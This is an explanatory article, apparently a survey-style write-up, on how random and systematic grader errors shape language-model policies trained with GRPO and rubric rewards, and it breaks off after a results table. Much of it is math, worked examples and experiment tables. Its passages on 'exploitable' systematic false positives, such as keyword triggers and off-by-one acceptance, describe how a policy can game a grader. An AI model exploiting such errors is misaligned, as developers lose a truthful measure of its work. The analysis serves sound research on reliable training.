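# How random and systematic grader errors affect policies trained by reinforcement learning

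## What does a grader's mistake do in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scorer gives it a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once the model can already write fluent text. Researchers call the model at this stage the *policy*. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability to each possible response, and training shifts these probabilities.

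In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often score responses by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the code against tests. Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, traces the name for this set-up, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to the Tülu 3 training recipe. Tasks in medicine, science and open-ended writing rarely have an answer key, so developers write a *rubric*, a list of checkable requirements called *criteria*, and have another language model decide which criteria a response meets. The program or model that does the scoring is the *grader*, which many papers call a verifier or judge.

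Reinforcement learning uses the grader's scores as the training signal, so a grading mistake alters the policy. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". A set of tests may pass code that fails on an input they don't cover, and a language model may give credit for a point that the response only hints at.

### One training step

Take the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" and a rubric with three criteria:

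1. States that ice is less dense than liquid water (weight 5).
2. Explains that the molecules in ice form an open lattice, which takes up more room (weight 3).
3. Makes a false statement about water (weight −2).

The negative weight marks a fault that a good response avoids.

A training step begins with the policy writing several responses to the same prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sampled sixteen per prompt; this example uses four. Response A explains both the density and the lattice. Response B says only that ice is less dense. Response C describes icebergs at length but never explains why they float. Response D says that ice is less dense, mentions that it forms crystals, and incorrectly adds that water is densest at 0 °C (the true figure is about 4 °C).

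The grader then receives the prompt, one response and the rubric, and returns a yes or a no for each criterion. The *rubric reward* turns these verdicts into one number. In the form that Mahmoud and colleagues use, with $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k = 1$ if the grader judges that criterion met (0 otherwise), it is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

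A response gets the weight of each desirable criterion it meets and each fault it avoids. Dividing the sum by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1. Response B meets criterion 1, misses criterion 2 and says nothing false, so it scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Response A scores 1.0 and D scores 0.5. C meets neither criterion but says nothing false, so it scores 0.2.

A reward of 0.7 has no fixed meaning for training, because the algorithm compares each response with the others in its group. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It computes an *advantage* for each response $i$:

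$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

$r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all $G$ responses in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The mean reward of the four responses is 0.6, so A and B have positive advantages and C and D have negative ones. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt in that step.

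The update comes last. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write its core as

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\eta$ for the step size, and the gradient term for the direction of change that makes response $y_i$ to prompt $x$ more probable. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Working systems usually add a limit on the size of each step, and often a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point.

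Now suppose the grader gets one of its twelve verdicts wrong. Response D mentions crystals, and the grader mistakes this for an explanation of the open lattice and marks criterion 2 as met.

| Response | Reward, all verdicts right | Advantage | Reward, one verdict wrong | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +1.37 | 1.0 | +1.10 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.34 | 0.7 | +0.08 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.37 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
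| D | 0.5 | −0.34 | 0.8 | +0.42 |

D is the only response that contains a falsehood, and the update now makes it more likely. The grader made no mistake on B, but B loses three quarters of its reinforcement because the mistake on D raised the average reward, and B's advantage is measured against that average. A mistake that makes a reward too low does similar damage. If the grader judges D correctly but overlooks the statement about density in response A, A's reward falls to 0.5 and its advantage to +0.14, and B becomes the response that the step reinforces most.

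### Counting a grader's mistakes

The training grader's score is called the *proxy reward* because it stands in for the quality that developers want. To check whether quality rises along with it, researchers need a *gold reward*, a score from a source they trust more. How much they can trust that source depends on the task. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained policies on decimal arithmetic, where the right answer is certain. Medical advice is harder to judge with certainty, so Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three strong language models from different companies and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. They treat this panel as a stronger reference but do not claim that its judgments are always correct.

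Measured against the gold standard, a grader can go wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a wrong response, or an unmet criterion, that the grader accepts. A *false negative* is a right response, or a met criterion, that it rejects. Suppose a grader returns 1,000 verdicts on criteria whose true status is known:

| | Truly met | Truly unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 540 | 80 |
| Grader rejects | 60 | 320 |
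| Total | 600 | 400 |

The grader is right 860 times, an accuracy of 86%. Its true positive rate is 540/600, or 90%, and its false positive rate is 80/400, or 20%. The difference between these two rates is *Youden's J*, which Rad and colleagues take from a 1950 paper by Youden:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}$$

For this grader, J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A J of 0 means the verdict carries no information, and a negative J means the grader is more likely to accept a wrong response than a right one. In Rad and colleagues' analysis of random errors, training improves the policy when J is positive and degrades it when J is negative.

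A grader can have high accuracy and a low J. If 900 of the 1,000 criteria were truly met, a grader that accepted everything would be 90% accurate, better than the grader in the table, but its J would be 0.

Published error figures need some care for the same reason. Mahmoud and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of their two training graders, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. The figures add up to 100%, so the last two are shares of all verdicts, and calculating J also requires the share of criteria that were truly unmet. If half were unmet, the false positive rate would be about 21% and J about 0.66. If only a quarter were, the false positive rate would be 41% and J about 0.5.

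### What the mistakes depend on

A confusion table records how often a grader errs and in which direction, but not which responses it gets wrong. Egashira and colleagues draw the main distinction, between random and systematic errors. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is actually correct, and not on anything else about the prompt or the response. Experimenters usually simulate such errors by flipping the correct reward with a fixed probability, so the false positive and false negative rates stay the same throughout training, whatever the policy does.

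A *systematic* error, which many papers call a bias, depends on some property of the prompt or the response, called its *trigger*. Egashira and colleagues give the examples of a grader that accepts a wrong answer because it is close to the right one, or because the response contains a particular keyword. The error rates can change during training because the policy may come to produce the trigger more or less often. Egashira and colleagues define systematic errors for a single right-or-wrong reward, but the definition also works for a rubric if applied to each criterion separately. The grader that accepted "crystals" as an account of the lattice made a systematic error if it would do so for any response containing that word.

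A policy cannot learn to exploit every systematic error. A grader may reject correct answers in an unusual format, but triggering this systematic false negative only lowers the policy's reward. A grader may also misjudge questions on one subject, but the policy does not choose its prompts. Gupta and Joshi therefore single out the *exploitable* error, a systematic false positive whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability depends on both the grader and the policy, so a grader that wrongly accepts answers only when they are in Latin does no harm as long as the policy never writes Latin.

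### Does the grader repeat its mistake?

A grader may misjudge the same response every time or only some of the time. An ordinary accuracy check cannot reveal the difference, so it is easy to miss.

Sorting theory has a simple version of this problem. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (2018) describes a model in which each comparison between two items has a small fixed probability of being wrong, independently of the other pairs, and repeating a comparison always returns the same result. Repeating a comparison and taking the majority result is an easy remedy for errors that are *resampled*, meaning drawn afresh at each attempt, but it is useless for *persistent* errors like these. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) note in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* that persistent errors make perfect sorting impossible.

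If a grader gets 20% of verdicts wrong and its errors are independent each time it grades, a majority vote over five gradings is wrong about 6% of the time. If it repeats the same errors every time, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single grading.

A deterministic program can only make persistent errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of mathematics graders that found one accepting answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. In a large set of problems, these false positives look random to someone who has not found the rule, but the program will accept 12,346 in place of 12,345 every time. Under a strict reading of Egashira and colleagues' definition, such a program makes no random errors, because its verdict depends only on the prompt and the response.

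Language models used as graders are only slightly less consistent. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models compare pairs of responses ten times, at the setting that should remove randomness from their output. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped between runs, depending on the model. Verdicts on rubric criteria seem to be at least as stable, though the samples are small. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 510 criteria five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. In a similar test in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 changed its verdict at least once on 2% of criteria when a strong model had written the rubric and on 9% when a weaker model had.

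A grader's consistency is not evidence of its accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had the small model LLaMA-3-8B score 300 short responses three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave 97.3% of the responses the same score all three times. But its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with one another, and were 23 points too high on average. Both the grader and the model that wrote the responses were weak by current standards, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about better graders.

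Even a different grader may repeat the same mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On a set of chemistry answers labeled by teaching assistants, 19% of its verdicts were wrong. When they gave the cases behind Jev's most confident errors to three language models, 96% of the new verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, whereas independent errors would have matched it about half the time.

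Researchers often inject resampled noise in their experiments, which affects how the results should be interpreted. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) drew new errors each time a prompt came up in training, and they note that their controlled tests do not model persistent blind spots. They also conclude that an error rate alone does not characterise what a policy learns from a grader.

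Suppose two graders both produce the confusion table above, with 86% accuracy and a J of 0.7. The first scatters its 80 false positives at random over the 400 unmet criteria. The second accepts every response that contains the word "crystal", which the untrained policy happens to use in 80 of the 400 cases. A developer who checks both graders before training will see identical tables, but the tables describe only the untrained policy's responses, and training changes what the policy writes. Two graders with the same error rate can therefore produce very different policies, depending on features of the errors and of the policy.

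## Why do random grading errors largely cancel out?

Random grading errors do less damage than the grader's error rate suggests. GRPO reinforces responses that score above the rest of their group. Random errors don't favour any particular kind of response, so over many groups they mostly cancel out, leaving a weaker version of the signal that a perfect grader would give.

### The signal keeps its direction and shrinks by J

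Let $r^*$ be the true reward of a response, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r$ be the reward the grader gives. The grader accepts a wrong response at the false positive rate, so a wrong response earns FPR on average. A right response earns 1 − FNR on average, which equals FPR + J, because J is 1 − FNR − FPR. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

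The average reward of the group follows the same rule. If $m^*$ is the mean true reward of the group, the expected mean reward is FPR + J$m^*$. Subtracting the mean removes FPR:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i - m] = J\,(r_i^* - m^*)$$

A grader that is too generous to every wrong response by the same amount therefore gains the policy nothing by that generosity alone. What its errors do is narrow the gap between right and wrong responses, by the factor J. Suppose the false positive rate is 20%, the false negative rate is 10%, and half of the responses are right:

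| Response | True reward | After subtracting the mean | Expected reward from the grader | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.5 | 0.9 | +0.35 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.35 |
| Group mean | 0.5 | | 0.55 | |

The learning signal is 0.35 instead of 0.5, which is 70% of its clean size, and J is 0.7.

A group of two responses, one right and one wrong, shows where the 70% comes from. The grader scores the right one higher only if it judges both correctly, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. It gives them the same score 26% of the time, so the policy learns nothing from those steps. In the remaining 2% it misjudges both and scores the wrong one higher. Subtracting the 2% of steps that push the policy the wrong way from the 72% that push it the right way leaves 70%.

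Random errors cancel only on average. Each reward is the expected value in the formula plus a leftover error, and any single leftover can be large. But the leftover averages zero for every response, whatever its wording, format or method, so on average it doesn't push the policy toward any kind of response. Systematic errors don't cancel this way, because responses with the trigger receive more or less reward on average than the formula predicts.

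*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives the same scaling when error rates differ between prompts. All the responses in a group answer the same prompt, so the constant still cancels. The shrinkage then varies by prompt, and the prompts that the grader marks reliably have more influence on training.

The same argument applies to each criterion of a rubric reward. On average, a criterion with a positive weight contributes FPR plus J times its true verdict, and a fault to avoid contributes FNR plus J times the credit the response deserves for avoiding it. GRPO removes the constants when it subtracts the mean, which leaves the weighted total multiplied by J.

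If the grader is better at some criteria than others, each criterion's weight is effectively multiplied by a different J. In the rubric about ice, suppose J is 0.9 for the statement about density (weight 5) and 0.3 for the explanation of the lattice (weight 3). The effective weights are then 4.5 and 0.9, so density counts five times as much as the lattice instead of less than twice as much. The policy therefore learns different priorities from the ones the developers wrote down, even though every error in this example is random within its criterion.

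### Learning over many steps

The scaling by J applies to one training step. Rad and colleagues worked out what happens over a whole training run by tracking $b$, the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly.

In their simplest model, one adjustable number in the policy sets $b$. An update changes this number in proportion to $b(1-b)$ times the difference between the average advantages of wrong and right responses. The factor $b(1-b)$ appears because the group must contain both kinds of response for the comparison to teach anything. The change in the number then moves $b$ by another factor of $b(1-b)$, because a probability near 0 or 1 is hard to shift. Finally, the average advantage of right responses exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma(b)$. Together these give the law of motion:

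$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

Here $t$ is the number of training steps, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\sigma(b)$ is the standard deviation of the grader's rewards. This standard deviation equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q = 1 - \text{FNR} - Jb$ is the share of responses the grader accepts.

Every factor on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

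- If J is above 0, the probability of a wrong answer falls towards 0.
- If J is 0, the probability has no tendency to move, though chance may make it drift.
- If J is below 0, the probability of a wrong answer rises towards 1.

According to this equation, a policy trained with a grader whose J is 0.1 eventually reaches the same level as one trained with a perfect grader. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. Their experiments on Python problems reproduced the change of direction at J = 0, but the runs lasted only two passes through the data, too short to test whether noisy and clean training finish at the same level.

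The prediction does not hold if the policy never produces a right answer to a prompt. In that case, $b$ is exactly 1 and stays there, because even a perfect grader has no right answer to reinforce.

The equation also describes the policy's average behaviour, as though each group were very large. With a finite group, the policy fluctuates around the predicted path, and Rad and colleagues estimate that these fluctuations shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the group size. A noisy grader and a small group are therefore separate sources of randomness in the same step.

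Rad and colleagues extend the model to a policy with several right methods and several wrong ones for each prompt. The speed then also depends on how the policy spreads its probability over these methods, but the sign of J still determines the direction. The extension assumes that the grader is equally likely to accept every wrong method. Random errors meet this condition by definition, but if a grader accepts one kind of wrong answer more often than others, J no longer determines the outcome.

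### What the same theory says about the cost

The factor J is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the group mean. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and noise changes that too. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the gradient then shrinks by

$$J \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{noisy}}}$$

where the two standard deviations are those of the true rewards and of the grader's rewards. For the grader with a 20% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate, the factor depends heavily on how good the policy already is:

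| Share of responses that are wrong | Gradient, as a share of its clean size |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| 1% | 0.23 |

The bottom row shows a problem that arises late in training. When 99% of the responses are right, a perfect grader gives nearly all of them the same score, so the standard deviation is small and a rare wrong response receives a large negative advantage. A grader with a 10% false negative rate also rejects some right responses, which keeps the standard deviation of its rewards near 0.3 and makes the rare wrong response's negative advantage much smaller.

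False negatives therefore change the shape of the learning curve. Rad and colleagues derive how the remaining error behaves late in training. With a perfect grader it is about $4/(\eta t)^2$, so doubling the length of training cuts it to a quarter. With any false negatives it is about $\sqrt{\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})}/(\eta J t)$, so doubling the length only halves it. Solving their equation numerically, from a starting point where half of the responses are wrong, gives the following training times in units of $1/\eta$:

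| Grader | J | Time to 10% wrong | Time to 1% wrong | Time to 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 5.3 | 20 | 63 |
| FPR 30%, FNR 0% | 0.7 | 6.7 | 24 | 76 |
| FPR 20%, FNR 10% | 0.7 | 8.2 | 52 | 440 |

The last two graders have the same J. Training with the one that has no false negatives takes about a fifth longer to reach 0.1% than training with a perfect grader, and training with the other takes seven times as long. "Rate, not fate" describes the limit of unlimited training. Real runs have a finite number of steps, so a delay this large lowers the final score.

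Early in training, the grader with only false negatives has the advantage instead. If a policy is wrong 87% of the time, as the one in Rad and colleagues' experiments was on average before training, most of the grader's verdicts are on wrong responses, and false positives inflate the standard deviation. At a J of 0.3, the equation predicts that a policy initially learns more than twice as fast from a grader with only false negatives as from one with only false positives. Their experiment agreed with the direction of this prediction, since false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives at equal J. Rad and colleagues connect this result to the late-training rates, but those rates favour the grader without false negatives, so the early phase is the better explanation.

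#### A penalty on moving away from the start

A penalty on the KL divergence pulls the policy back towards its starting point, and the policy settles where this pull balances that of the reward. Random grading errors weaken only the reward's pull, so the policy settles closer to its starting point, and longer training cannot change that.

El Mansouri and colleagues derive the balance point for GRPO. If $b_0$ is the probability of a wrong answer before training, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and a small stabilising constant is left aside, the policy settles where

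$$\log\frac{1-b}{b} = \log\frac{1-b_0}{b_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma(b)}$$

If a policy starts with half of its answers wrong and the penalty strength is 2, the formula gives a final error of 24% with a perfect grader and 32% with the grader whose J is 0.7 (FPR 20%, FNR 10%). El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final error is always higher with a noisy grader than with a perfect one, but still lower than the starting error as long as J is positive.

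Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own equation. Under a KL penalty, a J of 0 leaves the policy where it began, and a negative J makes it worse without causing total collapse. The weaker the penalty, the closer the final policy is to the one reached without a penalty. Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues both set the penalty to zero in their experiments, so their results don't include this effect. Gupta and Joshi treat the penalty and the fixed training budget as the main reasons why errors that only delay training in theory reduce accuracy in practice.

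#### Clipping

*Clipping*, the usual limit on the size of a training step, compares each token's new probability with its old one. Once the ratio of new to old leaves a fixed range (0.8 to 1.28 in Plesner and colleagues' experiments), moving it further in the rewarded direction doesn't increase the training objective.

This limit treats positive and negative advantages differently. Suppose the ratio has reached 1.4. A token with an advantage of +1 contributes 1.28 to the training objective because the limit caps it, while a token with an advantage of −1 contributes −1.4 because the cap doesn't apply. If errors flip the sign half of the time, the average contribution is −0.06, whereas simple scaling predicts 0. Plesner and colleagues show that when errors reverse a whole group's advantages, clipping adds a term of this kind for any flip rate, and that this term pulls the ratio back towards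 the band.

The effect is absent from the first update on a batch, when every ratio is exactly 1. Rad and colleagues show that clipping matters little as long as the steps are small compared with the width of the band. It matters more when an algorithm reuses a batch for several large steps. Plesner and colleagues caution that the optimiser they used, Adam, rescales each gradient according to the size of recent ones, so shrinking the gradient by J need not shrink the change in the policy by J.

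### When one error hits the whole group

The derivation of the factor J uses only the average error on each response, so the errors on different responses don't have to be independent. Plesner and colleagues give an extreme case in which one random decision covers the whole group. With probability $p$, the grader flips every test result for every response, and otherwise it makes no mistakes.

A flip turns each reward $r_i$ into $1 - r_i$. The group mean becomes $1 - m$, so each response's distance from the mean changes sign:

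$$(1 - r_i) - (1 - m) = -(r_i - m)$$

The standard deviation stays the same. The full set of advantages, $A$, therefore becomes exactly $-A$, and the expected advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)\,A + p\,(-A) = (1-2p)\,A$$

With a 10% flip rate, nine groups in ten push the policy in the right direction at full strength and one pushes it equally hard in the opposite direction, which leaves 80% of the signal. In general, a flip rate of $p$ leaves a fraction $1 - 2p$, which again equals J because both error rates are $p$ here. This time, dividing by the standard deviation does not change the result, because a flip leaves the standard deviation the same.

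The identity does not hold exactly when some rewards are exempt from flipping. In Plesner and colleagues' training runs, a response without a proper code block received a penalty of −0.25, which was never flipped. In a group that contains such a response, a flip no longer reverses the advantages exactly. Because of this penalty, the policy could still learn to produce code blocks even at a 50% flip rate, where $1 - 2p$ is zero. Clipping also breaks the identity, for the reason already given.

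Errors that flip each verdict independently affect training differently from errors that flip a whole group's verdicts at the same rate. Consider a group of eight correct responses. A perfect grader gives them equal scores, so the policy correctly gets no update from the group. If the whole group flips, all eight scores drop to 0 and there is still no update. If each verdict flips independently with a probability of 10%, at least one response gets a wrong score in 57% of such groups. When exactly one does, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.6 and each of the others +0.4. These updates average out because each response is equally likely to be the one misgraded, but they add randomness that whole-group flips do not. An experiment that injects whole-group noise is therefore a mild test of random error.

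Experiments with whole-group noise also cannot show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. In another of Plesner and colleagues' set-ups, one random decision per group turned every failure into a pass and another turned every pass into a failure. When only one of the two happens, all the group's rewards become equal and the group has no effect on training. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged.

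The errors of real graders are neither fully shared nor fully independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, collected 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and scored them with rule-based graders. The errors within a group had a correlation of about 0.53. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent errors, where $k$ is the group size and $\rho$ the correlation:

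$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For eight answers and a correlation of 0.53, the errors average out only about as well as they would across 1.7 independent answers.

A correlation could arise even if the errors on each prompt are independent, because the figure pools groups from easy prompts, which may contain few errors, with groups from hard prompts, which may contain many. Xin does not separate this effect from real dependence between errors on the same prompt. The correlation was near zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. That pattern fits a grader that mishandles certain notations, which would be a systematic error, and the factor J would then not apply.

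### Averaging over the criteria of a rubric

Errors can also cancel within a single score if the grader uses a rubric. Suppose the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the grader flips each verdict with a probability of 10%. Each verdict then has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, whatever the true verdict is. If the ten errors are independent, the average of the verdicts has a tenth of that variance, 0.009, and a standard deviation of about 0.095.

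If the ten verdicts are always wrong together, averaging them doesn't reduce the noise when the correct verdicts are all the same. For example, a response that meets all ten criteria scores 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so its score has a standard deviation of 0.3, the same as a single verdict. If a response meets five criteria and misses five, flipping every verdict leaves its score at 0.5.

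Neither case describes a real language model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited twelve language models that score essays and found that they show what psychologists call *halo*, the tendency of a rater's overall impression to influence separate judgments. After the analysis controlled for the essays' real quality, the scores for different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across the models. Essay traits are not yes-or-no criteria, and the halo measurements changed considerably with the calibration method, so these numbers are only a guide. If errors on ten rubric criteria were correlated to the same degree, the formula above would give about three effective criteria instead of ten, and a standard deviation of 0.17.

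Developers can try to limit halo by asking the grader about one criterion at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch did so in their main runs, following earlier research that recommends separate judgments for this reason. Separate questions stop one verdict from directly influencing the next, but the grader can still misread the same passage in the same way each time.

Unequal weights also reduce the benefit, because one heavy criterion can make a long rubric nearly as noisy as a short one. With independent 10% flips, the score of the ice rubric (weights 5, 3 and 2) has a standard deviation of about 0.18, not much lower than it would be with two equally weighted criteria.

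Criteria that depend on one another create a further difficulty. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, a plain weighted sum treats each criterion as a separate contribution, although real rubrics often contain prerequisites. One criterion might be that a solution uses the right formula, and the next that it applies the formula correctly. If the solution fails the first, it should get no credit for the second, but a plain sum adds that credit anyway when the grader marks the second as met. The survey argues that ignoring such links lets credit spread to criteria that do not deserve it and enlarges the effect of a single wrong verdict.

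The remaining noise matters more when the responses in a group have similar true scores, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. If the ten errors are independent and the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the shrinkage formula leaves 86% of the clean signal. If the policy has become consistent and the standard deviation is only 0.05, noise makes up most of the spread and 39% of the signal is left. The errors still average out in expectation, because every response in the group is equally likely to benefit from one. They don't average out when only the top-scoring response out of many is selected, because an error has often raised that response's score.

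## How much random error has training tolerated in experiments?

To test the theory, researchers start with a grader they trust, such as a set of unit tests, and flip some of its verdicts at random. The flip rate determines J before training starts. After training, they score the policy with the original grader.

The losses in these experiments range from less than one point to about thirty, and J explains only part of that variation. They also depend on whether each random decision flips a single verdict or a whole group's, on the training set-up, and on the model. All the policies had 9 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

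### Flips that reverse a whole group

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The policy wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. In the main experiment, one random draw for each group of 16 programs decided whether to reverse all of the group's test results. Before training, the model's average reward on 90 held-out problems was 0.487. The table gives its average reward over two evaluations near the end of training.

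| Flip rate | J | Runs | Held-out reward | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The observed loss stays below one point up to a flip rate of 20%, but the interval at 20% includes losses of almost three points. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs. Every run used the same 90 problems, so a different set of problems could give different results.

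The loss in performance also depends on the measure. The policy's first attempt passed all three tests on 81.4% of problems after clean training and on 75.6% after training with 40% flips. Correct programs became rarer, but the share of problems the policy solved at least once in 16 attempts was 89.4% in both cases.

Plesner and colleagues also tried GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting. The model scored 0.540 before training, 0.600 after clean training, and 0.603 after training with 30% flips. Since clean training added only six points, a loss from the flips would have been hard to detect.

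Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, ran a similar test on mathematics. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. For each question selected for flipping, they flipped the rewards of all four responses. The untrained model solved about 5% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems. With 40% flips, the trained model's best score was 72.02%, against 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50% flips, where J is 0, training failed.

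The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B tolerated flips about as well, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, even though J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning ability, which also limited its performance with clean rewards.

PPO may have contributed. Suppose all four responses to a question are wrong and a flip gives each a reward of 1. Under GRPO, the step has no effect because the rewards are equal. Under PPO, the rewards exceed the learned prediction, which might be 0.3, so the step reinforces four wrong responses. These steps cancel out over time, but each one is a large random change to the policy, and they happen more often with a weak model because it gets all four responses wrong on more questions.

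### Flips that hit single responses

Lv and colleagues chose whole-question flips because they expected that flipping each response separately would only slow learning down. Plesner and colleagues compared the two directly and found that separate flips did more damage. They tested four flip structures, all with a 10% flip rate, so J was always 0.8. The table shows the best held-out reward for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B.

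| What one random decision flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every test result in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests of one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test result of one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips shared by the whole group lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while flips that differed between programs lowered it by three to five. This fits the theory, in which only the second kind creates false differences within a group whose programs are all correct. Such groups become common late in training.

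Most of the noisy results in this table come from one or two runs, so chance may account for some of the differences. In another experiment, Plesner and colleagues did one run for each setting of unequal false positive and false negative rates. Swapping the two rates should have made no difference, but the matching pairs differed by up to 2.6 points, which gives a rough idea of how much results can vary by chance. Separate flips probably do cause extra harm, since the effect appears in both models, but its size is uncertain.

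Rad and colleagues used separate flips in all their runs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,200 Python problems, with eight responses per prompt and five runs per setting. They measured how many of 594 held-out problems the policy solved at the first attempt. Before this training, the model solved 12.8%.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
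| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose during training at every positive J, barely moved at 0 and fell at −0.1, as the theory predicts. At a J of 0.7, noise reduced accuracy by 2.2 points, more than a quarter of the 8 points that clean training gained. In Plesner and colleagues' whole-group runs, 30% flips removed only about a twentieth of the gain from clean training.

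Accuracy collapsed much faster at a J of −0.1 than the equation predicts. The speed of learning should be proportional to the size of J, but accuracy fell by 12.6 points at −0.1 and rose by only 5.8 points at 0.7 in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be partly because responses grow past the length limit as the policy gets worse, and the software gives every truncated response a reward of zero. Those errors depend on length, so they are no longer random.

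### Larger losses and the training set-up

El Mansouri and colleagues also flipped each response's grade separately, and some of their losses are far larger. They trained five small models on mathematics with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Policy | Benchmark | Clean rewards | J = 0.7 (FPR 10%, FNR 20%) | J = 0.3 (FPR 30%, FNR 40%) |
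|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

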